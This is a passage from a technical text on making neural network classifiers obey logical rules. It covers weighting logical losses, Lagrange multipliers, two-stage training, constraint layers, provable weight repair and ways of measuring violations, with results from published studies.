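L₂ + λ₂C₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling L₁ and L₂ leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₂ − C₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₂ cannot be larger than C₁.

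In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). To leave room for the rules to help, they used only 10%, 50% or 90% of the training data and mislabelled 10% of it. For the first two datasets, the rules described which classes resemble each other. For example, if the score for "car" is at least 0.1, the score for "truck" must be at least as high as the score for "dog".

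For each logic, they tried at least 15 values of λ between 0 and 10 and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and constraint accuracy, which is the share of images on which the rules hold. The table also includes two implications that were not in the previous section. Kleene-Dienes takes the larger of 1 − a and b, and Yager raises b to the power a.

| Logic | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | Constraint accuracy | λ | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Constraint accuracy | λ |
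|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 84.3% | – | 79.1% | 48.7% | – |
| DL2 | 77.9% | 89.2% | 0.6 | 78.6% | 52.2% | 0.4 |
| Gödel | 63.5% | 91.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 81.6% | 1.2 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 75.4% | 80.6% | 0.8 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6% | 97.3% | 4 | 76.1% | 87.8% | 6 |
| Product logic (b/a) | 67.3% | 95.5% | 3 | 74.8% | 88.7% | 10 |
| Reichenbach | 76.8% | 92.6% | 0.8 | 79.1% | 80.5% | 0.8 |
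| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 77.1% | 93.6% | 0.8 | 78.3% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Reichenbach, squared scores | 76.9% | 95.9% | 1 | 78.3% | 90.7% | 1.6 |
| Yager | 74.1% | 80.2% | 1 | 77.8% | 73.2% | 0.8 |

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that constraint accuracy rose significantly under every logic, while prediction accuracy fell slightly. This describes the CIFAR-10 results well, but on Fashion-MNIST, constraint accuracy fell under Kleene-Dienes and Yager, and prediction accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points under Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic. The traffic-sign rule required each group of similar signs to have a combined score near 0 or near 1. Constraint accuracy there rose from 50% to 74–78%, while prediction accuracy fell from 90% to 85–88%.

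Both kinds of accuracy moved up and down as λ increased, so the results for one value were a poor guide to the next. Short runs also did not reliably predict the results of long ones. By the inequality above, the irregularity must come from training that misses the minimum, or from the difference between the loss on the training data and the thresholded rule on the test images. An engineer should therefore start with widely spaced values, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, and repeat each with several random seeds.

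A badly chosen λ could also make a weak logic look better than a strong one. Affeldt and colleagues argue that such experiments are not a clear, principled way to determine which logic is suitable.

### Automatic balancing

In their later full paper, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (2024), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan replaced the trial values of λ with GradNorm, which adjusts the weights of both losses during training so that the losses fall at similar rates. They also added the search for violating images, which made the rules much harder to satisfy.

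The losses in accuracy were often larger than in 2023. On CIFAR-10, the Łukasiewicz logic raised constraint accuracy from 72% to 97% but lowered prediction accuracy from 60% to 54%, while DL2 halved prediction accuracy to 30%. With a different rule on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the Łukasiewicz logic lowered constraint accuracy from 45% to 14%, although every other logic raised it. In the best result on the traffic signs, constraint accuracy rose from 22% to 99% and prediction accuracy fell from 57% to 35%.

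Part of that last fall may have been unavoidable, because the rule covered every image within 0.6 of a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance is enough to turn any photograph plain grey, so the regions around all the photographs overlap. To satisfy the rule fully, a network would have to keep each group's combined score either near 0 in all the regions or near 1 in all of them. It would therefore have to put every sign in the same group.

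GradNorm can fail. On MNIST, it lowered the constraint's weight, λ, until it became negative, which rewards violations, and constraint accuracy later dropped sharply. Flinkow and colleagues advise stopping before this happens. Saving the network's weights after every epoch makes that possible, and a lower limit of zero on λ prevents training from rewarding violations.

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* uses a simpler method. Flinkow and colleagues divide the size of the ordinary loss's gradient by the size of the logical loss's gradient and set λ in proportion to the result. If the sizes are 0.5 and 2, a λ of 0.25 gives both losses equal influence. When the network nearly satisfies the rule, the logical gradient shrinks and the ratio grows, so λ needs an upper limit.

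In the 2025 journal version of their comparison, Flinkow and colleagues also ran a formal verifier on the trained networks. According to the 2025 framework paper, which cites that comparison, training with a logical loss gives almost no formal guarantees. In both versions of the comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with and without the rules side by side. They did not correct a finished classifier, whose saved weights might limit the loss of accuracy.

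### A weight that follows the violations

A Lagrange multiplier is a λ that rises while the network violates the constraint too much and falls once it does better than required. The engineer chooses c, the highest acceptable logical loss, instead of λ. The network trains for a while with the current λ, the program measures the logical loss C, and the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − c))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 1, η = 5 and c = 0.02 at the start, three updates might go as follows:

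| Update | Measured C | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5 × 0.28 = 1.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 × (−0.01) = −0.05 | 2.85 |

The limit c is easier to choose than λ if C is averaged only over inputs for which the antecedent is true. Otherwise, if the rule rarely applies, the network can meet the limit before training begins. Because λ falls slowly after the network reaches the limit, the correction can go further than the engineer intended.

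If λ settles above zero, its value is roughly how much the ordinary loss would fall per unit increase in c. At 2.85, relaxing c by 0.01 would lower the ordinary loss by about 0.03. If the network cannot reach the limit, λ keeps rising. For example, if two conflicting rules kept C at 0.5, λ would grow by 2.4 at every update until the ordinary loss hardly mattered. A steadily rising λ is therefore a reason to stop training and look for a conflict between the rules, between the rules and the labels, or between the rules and what the unfrozen layers can learn.

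### Two-stage training

Another way to protect accuracy is to let the network learn mostly from the labels first and give the rules more influence later. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, with networks that predict a case's outcome from its events so far. They used one log of hospital sepsis cases, two of loan applications and one of traffic fines.

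The first stage lasts five epochs. It maximises 0.8 times the satisfaction of the labels plus 0.2 times the satisfaction of the rules. The program then scores each rule on validation data:

score = mean satisfaction × e^(−k × variance)

Here k is 1 or 2, and the variance measures how much the rule's satisfaction differs from case to case. With k = 1, a rule with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.05 scores 0.86, and one with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2 scores 0.41. The program discards rules that score below a threshold, then trains the network for 50 more epochs on the labels and the remaining rules.

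The table gives F1 scores for the versions built on an LSTM, a type of network for sequences. These scores are for predicted outcomes, whereas the earlier ones were for formulas.

| Log | Conventional LSTM | Logic, labels only | Labels and all rules at once | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.6% | 69.1% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| Loans 2012 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 45.0% | 57.3% |
| Loans 2017 | 69.5% | 69.7% | 66.3% | 70.7% |
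| Traffic fines | 66.9% | 67.3% | 46.4% | 68.2% |

Adding all the rules at once made the predictions worse on every log, and severely worse on the sepsis cases. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to networks that satisfied the rules without learning the task. The two-stage version did best throughout, but it differs from the all-at-once version in both the weighting and the pruning, so the experiment does not show which change helped. The study reports no violation rates.

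Pruning would be a mistake when the purpose is to correct a fault, because a rule that the network breaks has a low mean satisfaction after the first stage. The quagga rule, with a level of 0.09 before retraining, would score at most 0.09 and probably be among the first removed. A rule whose antecedent is hardly ever true would score close to 1 and be kept. Learning the labels first is easier to apply here, since a network that restarts from its saved weights has already done this.

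### When accuracy must fall and when it can rise

If 5% of the labels in a test set contradict the rule, a classifier that always obeys the rule gets all of those examples wrong. Its accuracy on that test cannot exceed 95%. A classifier that breaks the rule on 2% of the examples could reach 97%, because it needs a violation to match each contradictory label. In general,

accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of contradictory labels) + (violation rate)

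A network with 98% accuracy must therefore lose at least 3 points to satisfy the constraint fully, while one with 90% need not lose any. If the labels that contradict the constraint are mistakes, the drop in measured accuracy does not mean the classifier has become worse.

A constraint can severely limit the accuracy a network can reach. *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks* (Detassis, Lombardi and Milano, 2020) describes Moving Targets, a method that gives priority to the constraint. A solver changes the training labels so that they satisfy the constraint, the network trains on the changed labels, and the process repeats. In one test, the constraint required a classifier to use all its classes about equally often.

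One of the datasets, Shuttle, has seven classes, and nearly four-fifths of its examples belong to one of them. With a tolerance of 5%, no class may receive more than 15% of the predictions. At best, the two largest classes contribute 15 points of accuracy each and the other five contribute about 6 together, so a network that satisfies the constraint cannot exceed 36% accuracy. The network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to between 37% and 39%, slightly above this limit because the network did not fully satisfy the constraint.

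If every label obeys the rule, enforcing it does not limit accuracy, and every prediction that violates it is an error. Suppose a network violates the rule on 60 of 1,000 test photographs. If retraining corrects 45 of those predictions and introduces 10 errors elsewhere, accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points. If retraining only replaces each wrong class with another wrong class that obeys the rule, the violations disappear but accuracy stays the same.

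The similarity rules in the 2023 comparison do not limit accuracy either. A classifier that always gave the correct class a score of 1 would satisfy all of them. The training therefore caused the falls of 10 to 14 points on Fashion-MNIST, since the rules did not require any loss of accuracy.

A true rule is most useful when the labels provide too little evidence. De Santis and colleagues ran a second test on the sepsis log, in which only 4% of the training cases complied with the rules, compared with 32% of the test cases. F1 rose from 73% for the conventional LSTM to 90% with two-stage training. This test favours the rules, because the researchers added test cases whose labels agreed with the rules. The gains on the other logs also did not shrink steadily as compliant training cases became more common. F1 rose by 6 points when 18% of training cases complied, by less than 1 point at 40% and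 by 9 points at 63%.

### The accuracy–satisfaction frontier

Plotting the networks from several retraining runs makes it easier to choose between them. Each network, including the original, is one point, with constraint accuracy on the horizontal axis and prediction accuracy on the vertical axis, both measured on validation data. For a rule that rarely applies, the horizontal axis should count only the inputs on which the antecedent is true, because otherwise all the points cluster at the right-hand edge.

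A point is dominated if another network is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The remaining points form the frontier. Of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks in the 2023 comparison, four are on it:

| Network | Constraint accuracy | Prediction accuracy | Accuracy lost per point of constraint accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 89.2% | 77.9% | – |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 93.6% | 77.1% | 0.2 |
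| Reichenbach, squared scores | 95.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.3% | 64.6% | 9 |

The network without rules is not on the frontier, because the DL2 network has higher prediction and constraint accuracy. The first three networks are within a point of one another in prediction accuracy. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.8 points either way, so their order could easily change. Moving to Łukasiewicz, however, lowers prediction accuracy by about 9 points for each point of constraint accuracy gained. Reichenbach with squared scores is the best choice here unless the last 1.3 points of constraint accuracy are essential.

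Flinkow and colleagues chose between epochs by multiplying prediction accuracy by constraint accuracy. This is convenient, but it can select a network that predicts too poorly to be useful. In their 2024 traffic-sign test, the product was 0.35 for the Gödel network, which misclassified almost two-thirds of the signs, and 0.13 for the network trained without the rule. When correcting a classifier, it is better to set a minimum prediction accuracy and then choose the network with the highest constraint accuracy among those that meet it.

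## Constraint layers and weight repair

A retrained network can still violate its constraint on an untested input. If even one violation is unacceptable, the engineer needs a guarantee. A constraint layer changes the network's outputs so that they always comply. In weight repair, a solver looks for new weights that provably make the network behave as required, either on a list of inputs or throughout a region of the input space.

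### A layer for one rule

Take the photograph with a shark score of 0.9 and a fish score of 0.2, and the rule that every shark is a fish. A layer placed after the network's last layer can enforce the rule like this:

shark′ = shark

fish′ = max(shark, fish)

Both final scores are 0.9. Because fish′ is never lower than shark′, the labels satisfy the constraint at any shared threshold, for every possible input and any weights.

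The layer could instead lower the shark score to 0.2 by taking the minimum. Both versions satisfy the rule but make different mistakes. If the photograph shows a dolphin, the first version adds a wrong "fish" label to the wrong "shark" label, while the second removes the error. If it shows a shark, the second version removes a correct label. The rule alone does not determine which score is wrong.

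### Training through the layer

An engineer can add a constraint layer to a finished network without any training or access to the weights. The layer changes only the outputs that break the rule and does not fix the fault in the network itself.

Alternatively, the engineer can train the network with the layer in place and compute the loss from shark′ and fish′. For a photograph of a shark with the scores above, both labels then push the shark score up, and the network's own fish score gets no gradient. The fish score can end up detecting only other fish, because the layer corrects it for sharks. Removing the layer is then no longer safe, since the network may give sharks a low fish score.

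This method can raise the score of a wrong class during training. Suppose a photograph of a trout has a shark score of 0.3 and a fish score of 0.2, so fish′ is 0.3. The loss is −log 0.3 for the label "fish" and −log 0.7 for "not a shark", and both terms depend only on the shark score. The gradient with respect to that score is −3.3 + 1.4 = −1.9, so training raises it. To prevent this, the loss for "fish" should use the network's own fish score whenever the photograph shows a fish other than a shark. Training then raises the fish score, which has a gradient of −5, and lowers the shark score, which has a gradient of 1.4.

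*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) is a software package that supports both ways of using a layer. The user supplies the number of outputs and a file with one rule per line, written as a linear inequality or as alternatives joined by "or". For example, "not y_0 or y_1 or y_2 or y_3" can express that every traffic light is red, yellow or green.

Training through the layer raised the average score of gene-function classifiers from 0.225 to 0.241 across eight datasets, with a similar gain on ROAD-R. The baselines had no layer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain could come from adding the layer after training.

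### Rules with alternatives and conditions

*MultiplexNet*, by Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), handles rules that offer alternatives. It rewrites the constraint as a list of terms joined by "or" and gives the network a separate output branch for each term. If an output must be at least 2 or at most −2, the branches are

h₁ = g(x) + 2

h₂ = −g(−x) − 2

where x is the unconstrained output and g is a function that is never negative. If g replaces negative numbers with 0, an x of 0.5 gives 2.5 in the first branch and −2 in the second. Either answer complies, and the network learns which branch to use.

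The list of terms can become very long. Twenty rules with two alternatives each can produce about a million terms. MultiplexNet also applies the same constraint to every input, so it cannot enforce a rule that holds only for photographs with a building.

*DisjunctiveNet*, by Pal and Li (2026), removes that restriction. For each input, the program determines which rules apply and then finds the nearest output that satisfies all of them, measuring distance by the sum of the changes to the scores. If the shark rule is "a shark score of at most 0.5, or a fish score of at least 0.5", and the scores are 0.9 for "shark" and 0.2 for "fish", raising the fish score by 0.3 is a smaller change than lowering the shark score by 0.4. The program therefore raises the fish score to 0.5 and leaves the shark score at 0.9.

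An "or" in a constraint leaves a gap between the permitted outputs, but Pal and Li use linear programming, which is fast but requires a region without gaps. Suppose an output must be at most 3 or at least 7, and the network produces 4.5. Filling the gap directly would allow 4.5, so Pal and Li first add the distance from 4.5 as a second coordinate. This turns the edges of the gap into the points (3, 1.5) and (7, 2.5), and filling the gap then adds the line between them. The lowest point on that line is (3, 1.5), so the solver returns 3, which is a permitted output.

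To keep this guarantee with several rules, the program has to check every combination of their alternatives. In a stress test with ten active rules, one prediction took 0.92 seconds. A looser version that treats the rules separately took 0.008 seconds, but it can return outputs that break the rules.

Pal and Li tested the layer on blood cells, with rules such as "if this gene is active enough, one of these cell types must have a high probability". The network had a single hidden layer of eight neurons.

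| Training cells | F1 without layer | F1 with layer | Compliance without layer | Compliance with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 11% | 91% |
| 117 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 49% | 95% |
| 469 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 74% | 88% |

The rules helped most when labels were scarce, but F1 varied so much between runs that none of the three differences is certain. The compliance figures are surprising because the proof guarantees 100% whenever the active rules do not conflict. The main text reports 100% for such cells, but the appendix tables, from which these figures come, give 88% to 95%. Pal and Li do not explain the discrepancy. When rules do conflict, the program skips the layer and returns the network's original output. An engineer should therefore still count violations in the finished program.

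### Solving for the last layer

*DeepSaDe*, by Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), finds weights that guarantee the network satisfies its constraints, so the trained network needs no solver. It handles constraints of the form "if the input meets condition P, the output meets condition C".

1. The program takes the lowest and highest value of each input from the training data.
2. It carries these bounds through the network. If a neuron computes 2x − 3y + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its result lies between −2 and 3.
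3. It copies the inputs that appear in P directly to the last layer, so that the solver can refer to them.
4. The solver chooses last-layer weights that satisfy the rule for every combination of values within the bounds and fit as many training examples as possible.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the earlier layers. This changes the bounds, so the solver has to run again before the guarantee holds.

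The bounds include combinations of values that no real input produces, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. The table compares DeepSaDe with a semantic loss on the first two tasks and with an unconstrained network on the third.

| Task and rule | Accuracy, DeepSaDe | Accuracy, comparison | Training time, DeepSaDe | Training time, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: reject applicants with a low salary and no credit history | 80.0% | 80.2% | 7 minutes | 45 seconds |
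| Songs: the Beatles are rock or pop | 80.1% | 82.5% | 110 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits: their sum exceeds 10 | 6.6% | 23.9% | 63 hours | 54 minutes |

A prediction on the digits counts as correct only if all four digits are right. The guarantee reduced accuracy only a little on the two small tabular datasets but a great deal on the images.

The network trained with the semantic loss obeyed the rule on 99.97% of the songs. But when a verification program searched near each song, changing no feature by more than a tenth of its range, it found a violation for 42% of the songs. DeepSaDe, which guarantees that the rule holds, had no violations.

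Its guarantee holds only within the bounds, so it may not cover an applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data. Goyal and colleagues also exclude rules about objects that the network must first recognise in pixels, so the street and quagga corrections are out of scope.

### Repairing listed inputs

Weight repair starts from a trained network and changes it as little as possible. *NNrepair*, by Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), works on one layer and one class at a time. It scores each weight by how much more signal it carries on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones. It then adds an unknown change δ to the highest-scoring weights, and a solver searches for values of δ that give every input in a chosen set the right class.

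In one example, a network has two inputs and two classes. It gives the input (0.6, 1) a score of 5.91 for class 0 and 5.62 for class 1, but the correct class is 1. One of the weights behind the class 1 score multiplies a neuron whose value is 3.2. Adding δ to that weight makes the score 5.62 + 3.2δ, which exceeds 5.91 when δ is greater than about 0.09.

The listed inputs that are already classified correctly put an upper bound on δ. The input (1, 1) belongs to class 0 and scores 8 for class 0 and 6 for class 1. The same neuron has a value of 4 for this input, so the class 1 score becomes 6 + 4δ. This must stay below 8, so δ must be less than 0.5. The solver returns 0.1.

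Usman and colleagues tested the method on networks for handwritten digits and on a CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 parameters. One digit network had learned from poisoned training data to label any image with a white square in the corner as a 7. Repairing its last layer raised accuracy on images with the square from 10% to 56% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 98.6% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of repair raised accuracy on poisoned images only from 16% to 20% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 0.6 points. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Usman and colleagues used the test results to choose the best settings.

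The solver needed less than a minute per class, but preparing the equations took 15 to 60 minutes. The lists contained only five misclassified and five correct images per class, plus up to 100 normal images for the poisoned networks. With longer lists, the solver often found no solution.

The guarantee covers only the listed images, and it may not hold even for them in the final network. NNrepair produces a separate network for each class and then combines them, for instance by applying all the last-layer changes at once. A change that raises the score for 7 can then outweigh one that corrects a 3. When the method repairs an inner layer, it guarantees only a pattern of active neurons that usually accompanies the right class.

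### Repairing whole regions

A list of inputs cannot cover the lender's rule that caps the risk score at 0.2 for incomes between £30,000 and £40,000 with no missed payments. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) handles such regions for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. The region divides into pieces on which the network's output, before any final sigmoid, is linear, so the highest output on each piece occurs at a corner.

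Suppose that only income varies, and that the sigmoid's input is a piecewise linear function of income whose slope changes only at £34,000. If that input is −2.0 at £30,000, −1.5 at £34,000 and −1.7 at £40,000, it cannot exceed −1.5 anywhere between £30,000 and £40,000. A risk score of 0.2 corresponds to an input of −1.39, so checking these three incomes is enough to show that the score stays below 0.2 across the whole range.

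Changing a weight normally moves the point where the slope changes, so the method keeps two sets of weights to prevent this. The original set determines which neurons are active, and the second set computes their values. If only one layer of the second set changes, every requirement at a corner is a linear inequality in the new weights. A linear program can then find the smallest change that satisfies all these inequalities, or show that no such change exists.

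Doubling the network changes its architecture. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network over input regions without changing its architecture, but they also describe each region by its corners. This is practical when only a few inputs vary, but if all 784 pixels of a small image can vary, the region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

PREPARED, introduced in Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), uses bounds instead of corners. It expresses the highest and lowest possible outputs in terms of the new weights, then looks for a small weight change that brings these bounds within the permitted range. Tao and Thakur used it to make CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet image classifiers and BERT sentiment classifiers robust to small changes around chosen inputs. The guarantee covers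 slight alterations of a chosen photograph, but doesn't extend to a photograph of the same scene from another angle.

When the constraint is equal treatment, a region can contain one applicant and all copies of that applicant that differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) use bounds to train the network towards the same decision throughout such a region. They report that the repair generalised to up to 96% of full datasets and up to 93% of the entire input space.

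Changing a weight can also affect inputs far from the region. Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, objects to weight changes in general for this reason and proposes altering the network's behaviour only locally. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) reports that this kind of local repair has fewer side effects than earlier methods. Repair is harder for images because one region can contain a huge number of linear pieces. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) therefore keeps the original weights and adds patch modules, using formal verification to fit them to the whole region.

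A guarantee can also cover the preservation of old behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies that an edit removes a behaviour throughout one region and preserves behaviour elsewhere, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Compliant but wrong

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a street scores of 0.7 for "desert road", 0.2 for "beach" and 0.1 for "street". A layer that forbids "desert road" sets that score to zero and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. The network now predicts "beach", which satisfies the constraint but is still wrong.

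Using a probe weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the layer relies on the earlier probe for "building, open sky and no sand", which is right 81% of the time whether or not a photograph shows this combination. If the network mistakes 34 of 100 such streets for desert roads, and the probe's errors are unrelated to the network's, the layer misses about 6 of the 34 mistakes. It also forbids the right answer for about 19 of every 100 real desert roads. Every output complies with the rule given the probe's results, but the classifier may be less accurate than it was without the layer.

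A soft constraint tolerates the probe's false alarms better than a constraint layer does, because the labels of the desert roads counteract them during training. A layer also has to evaluate the condition on every new input, so a rule based on map coordinates fails when a camera does not record coordinates.

Hard constraints can also apply to explanations of the output. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) enforces them on the Grad-CAM heat maps of ImageNet classifiers. For example, an expert could require the sky to contribute little to the heat map for "desert road". But a heat map only summarizes how the network reaches its answer, so meeting this constraint would not prove that replacing the sky leaves the class unchanged.

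### Choosing between retraining, layers and repair

| Approach | Constraints | Networks | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a logical loss | Any rule with a usable loss, including rules about concepts and pairs of inputs | Any network that the engineer can train | Violations may remain, and predictions on unrelated inputs may change |
| Layer added afterwards | Rules about outputs, with conditions that the program can evaluate in use | Any size, because the layer handles only the outputs | Can replace a right answer with a wrong one; complex rules slow down predictions |
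| Layer used in training | The same | Any network that the engineer can train | The network comes to depend on the layer |
| Solver for the last layer | Rules with conditions on the raw inputs, within bounds | Fully connected networks | Sometimes much lower accuracy; training takes 10 to 500 times as long |
| Repair of listed inputs | The right class for each listed input | Tested up to 890,000 parameters | Lost 0 to 4 points of accuracy on normal images in NNrepair's tests |
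| Repair of regions | Limits on the outputs throughout a region | Tested on TinyImageNet and BERT classifiers | New weights can change predictions outside the region; local patches reduce this |

A constraint layer is the best choice for class hierarchies and mutual exclusion, because these rules need no probe and the layer guarantees them for every input. Weight repair suits a short list of known failures, or a numerical rule over a few inputs, when the engineer wants to change the network as little as possible.

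The street and quagga rules depend on concepts in the image, so retraining is the better starting point for both. If the cameras reliably record their coordinates, the engineer can add a layer to the retrained street classifier that forbids "desert road" in towns. The layer will change fewer predictions the better the retraining has worked.

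## Measuring whether the constraint holds

According to *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), a claim common to Logic Tensor Networks, DL2 and similar systems is that lowering the logical loss drives the network to satisfy the true-or-false rule behind it. We have to measure whether this has happened in a particular network, and different measures can give very different impressions of the same network.

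### One rule on a fixed set of inputs

Suppose a network fully satisfies a rule on 960 of 1,000 test inputs and completely breaks it on the other 40. The rule's antecedent is true on only 50 inputs, including those 40.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction level, p = 1 | How true is the rule on average? | 0.96 |
| Satisfaction level, p = 2 | How true is it if bad violations count for more? | 0.80 |
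| Satisfaction level, p = 5 | How true is it if they count for much more? | 0.47 |
| Lowest degree of truth | How bad is the worst input in the set? | 0 |
| Violation rate | How often does a prediction break the rule? | 4% |
| Conditional violation rate | When the rule applies, how often does the network break it? | 80% |

The three satisfaction levels come from the averaging formula used in training, with only p changed, so a reported level means little without its value of p. Badreddine and colleagues count a formula as true once its value reaches a chosen threshold between 0.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.75, this rule counts as true at p = 2 and false at p = 5.

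Even when p is known, the level does not determine the violation rate. If 1,000 photographs all have a shark score of 0.4 and a fish score of 0.5, the rule that sharks are fish has a degree of truth of 1 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 on each of them, so the level is 0.80 for every p. But at a threshold of 0.5, the network predicts "shark" for none of them, so it never breaks the rule.

The conditional violation rate is the most informative of these numbers for evaluating a correction, because the other 950 inputs satisfy the rule whatever the network predicts.

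Every measure also needs a value from before the retraining. In their 2023 comparison of logics, Flinkow and colleagues point out that the networks in the original DL2 experiments already satisfied some of the rules without DL2. One stability rule held for 94.5% of Fashion-MNIST images without DL2 and 98.4% after training with it. For a rule limiting how fast the outputs may change as the input changes, the figure rose from 5.6% to 99.8%. The final figures are similar, but the training had a large effect only on the second rule.

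### Many rules at once

When there are many rules, a common measure is the share of predictions that break at least one. This share can be high even if the network rarely breaks any particular rule. If a network broke each of 243 rules on 1% of its predictions, independently of the others, about 91% of its predictions (1 − 0.99²⁴³) would break at least one.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models on the driving dataset ROAD-R without using its 243 rules. Each model draws boxes around road users and traffic lights and scores every label for each box. A label applies if its score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 0.9. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, and up to 99% did at 0.9. Giunchiglia and colleagues later put the minimum share at 89% in *Machine Learning with Requirements*.

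Some of these violations are dangerous. All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green. In one case, the model had labelled the same light correctly one frame earlier.

The percentages alone do not show how common such contradictions are. Most predictions broke roughly two rules. The models may have broken many rules occasionally, as in the calculation above, or the same two nearly every time. Two of the 243 rules require labels to be present: every box must have an agent, such as a car or a traffic light, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A box with no labels above the threshold breaks exactly these two. Such omissions probably account for many of the violations at 0.9, where few scores are high enough to count. A violation rate for each rule would separate the omissions from the contradictions.

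A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how often it followed the rules. The RCGRU model was more accurate than C2D but broke the rules more often. Similarly, in the diabetes predictions in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, random forests had the fewest violations but the lowest accuracy five years ahead.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried two remedies on ROAD-R. The first added a logical loss to training, with three fuzzy logics and constraint weights of 1, 10 and 100. The second left the network unchanged and corrected its output. For each prediction that broke a rule, a solver looked for the set of label additions and removals with the lowest total penalty that satisfied all 243 rules. This took about a millisecond.

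The table gives each model's mean average precision, which measures how well its scores rank correct boxes above wrong ones for each label. A box counts as correctly placed if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

| Model | Original | Best logical loss | Correction with fewest changes | Correction weighted by reliability | Best combination of loss and correction |
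|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.97 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 28.16 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.91 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.98 |

The logical loss accounted for most of the gain in precision, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. One likely reason is that this count ignores partial progress. If a prediction breaks two rules and training fixes one of the violations, the logical loss falls by about half, but the prediction is still counted as breaking a rule.

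Output correction removed every violation, at least at the threshold for which the solver made the correction. Precision fell for all six models when every label change carried the same penalty, but it stayed the same or rose slightly when the penalty was higher for changing labels that the model usually predicts well and was confident about.

The gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because each entry is the best result over several constraint weights or thresholds. Under a stricter test of box placement, every version of the logical loss made RCLSTM less precise.

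### Which data to measure on

The violation rate on the training photographs shows whether training worked as intended. If the street classifier still breaks its rule on them, the cause may be a low constraint weight, a frozen layer or a conflict with the labels. Even if it follows the rule, it may have memorised the few photographs to which the rule applies.

Held-out photographs from the same source can reveal memorisation. Photographs from other towns, seasons and cameras test whether the correction still works under different conditions. The expert should also choose some cases deliberately, such as streets under an open sky with few buildings in view. These provide many relevant examples quickly, but they cannot show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

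The overall violation rate is the conditional rate multiplied by how often the antecedent is true. If a classifier breaks the rule on 34% of the photographs to which it applies, and the rule applies to 2% of all photographs, the overall violation rate is about 0.7%. In a town where the rule applies to 30% of photographs, the same classifier would have an overall violation rate of about 10%, even if it handled each kind of street exactly as before.

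People, not the probe used in training, should decide which test photographs meet the antecedent. In the earlier example of a rare antecedent, more than nine in ten of the photographs the probe flagged were false alarms. A conditional violation rate computed on the flagged photographs would mostly describe photographs to which the rule doesn't apply.

The result for each photograph is also worth keeping. Badreddine and colleagues describe a query that applies a formula to unseen examples and returns a degree of truth for each, instead of a single level for all of them. Sorting the photographs by degree of truth lets the expert look at the worst cases first.

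### What zero violations prove

Suppose the corrected classifier makes no violations on n test photographs to which the rule applies. If its true conditional violation rate is v, and the photographs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − v)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of v for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

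| Relevant photographs, none with a violation | Upper 95% limit on the conditional violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

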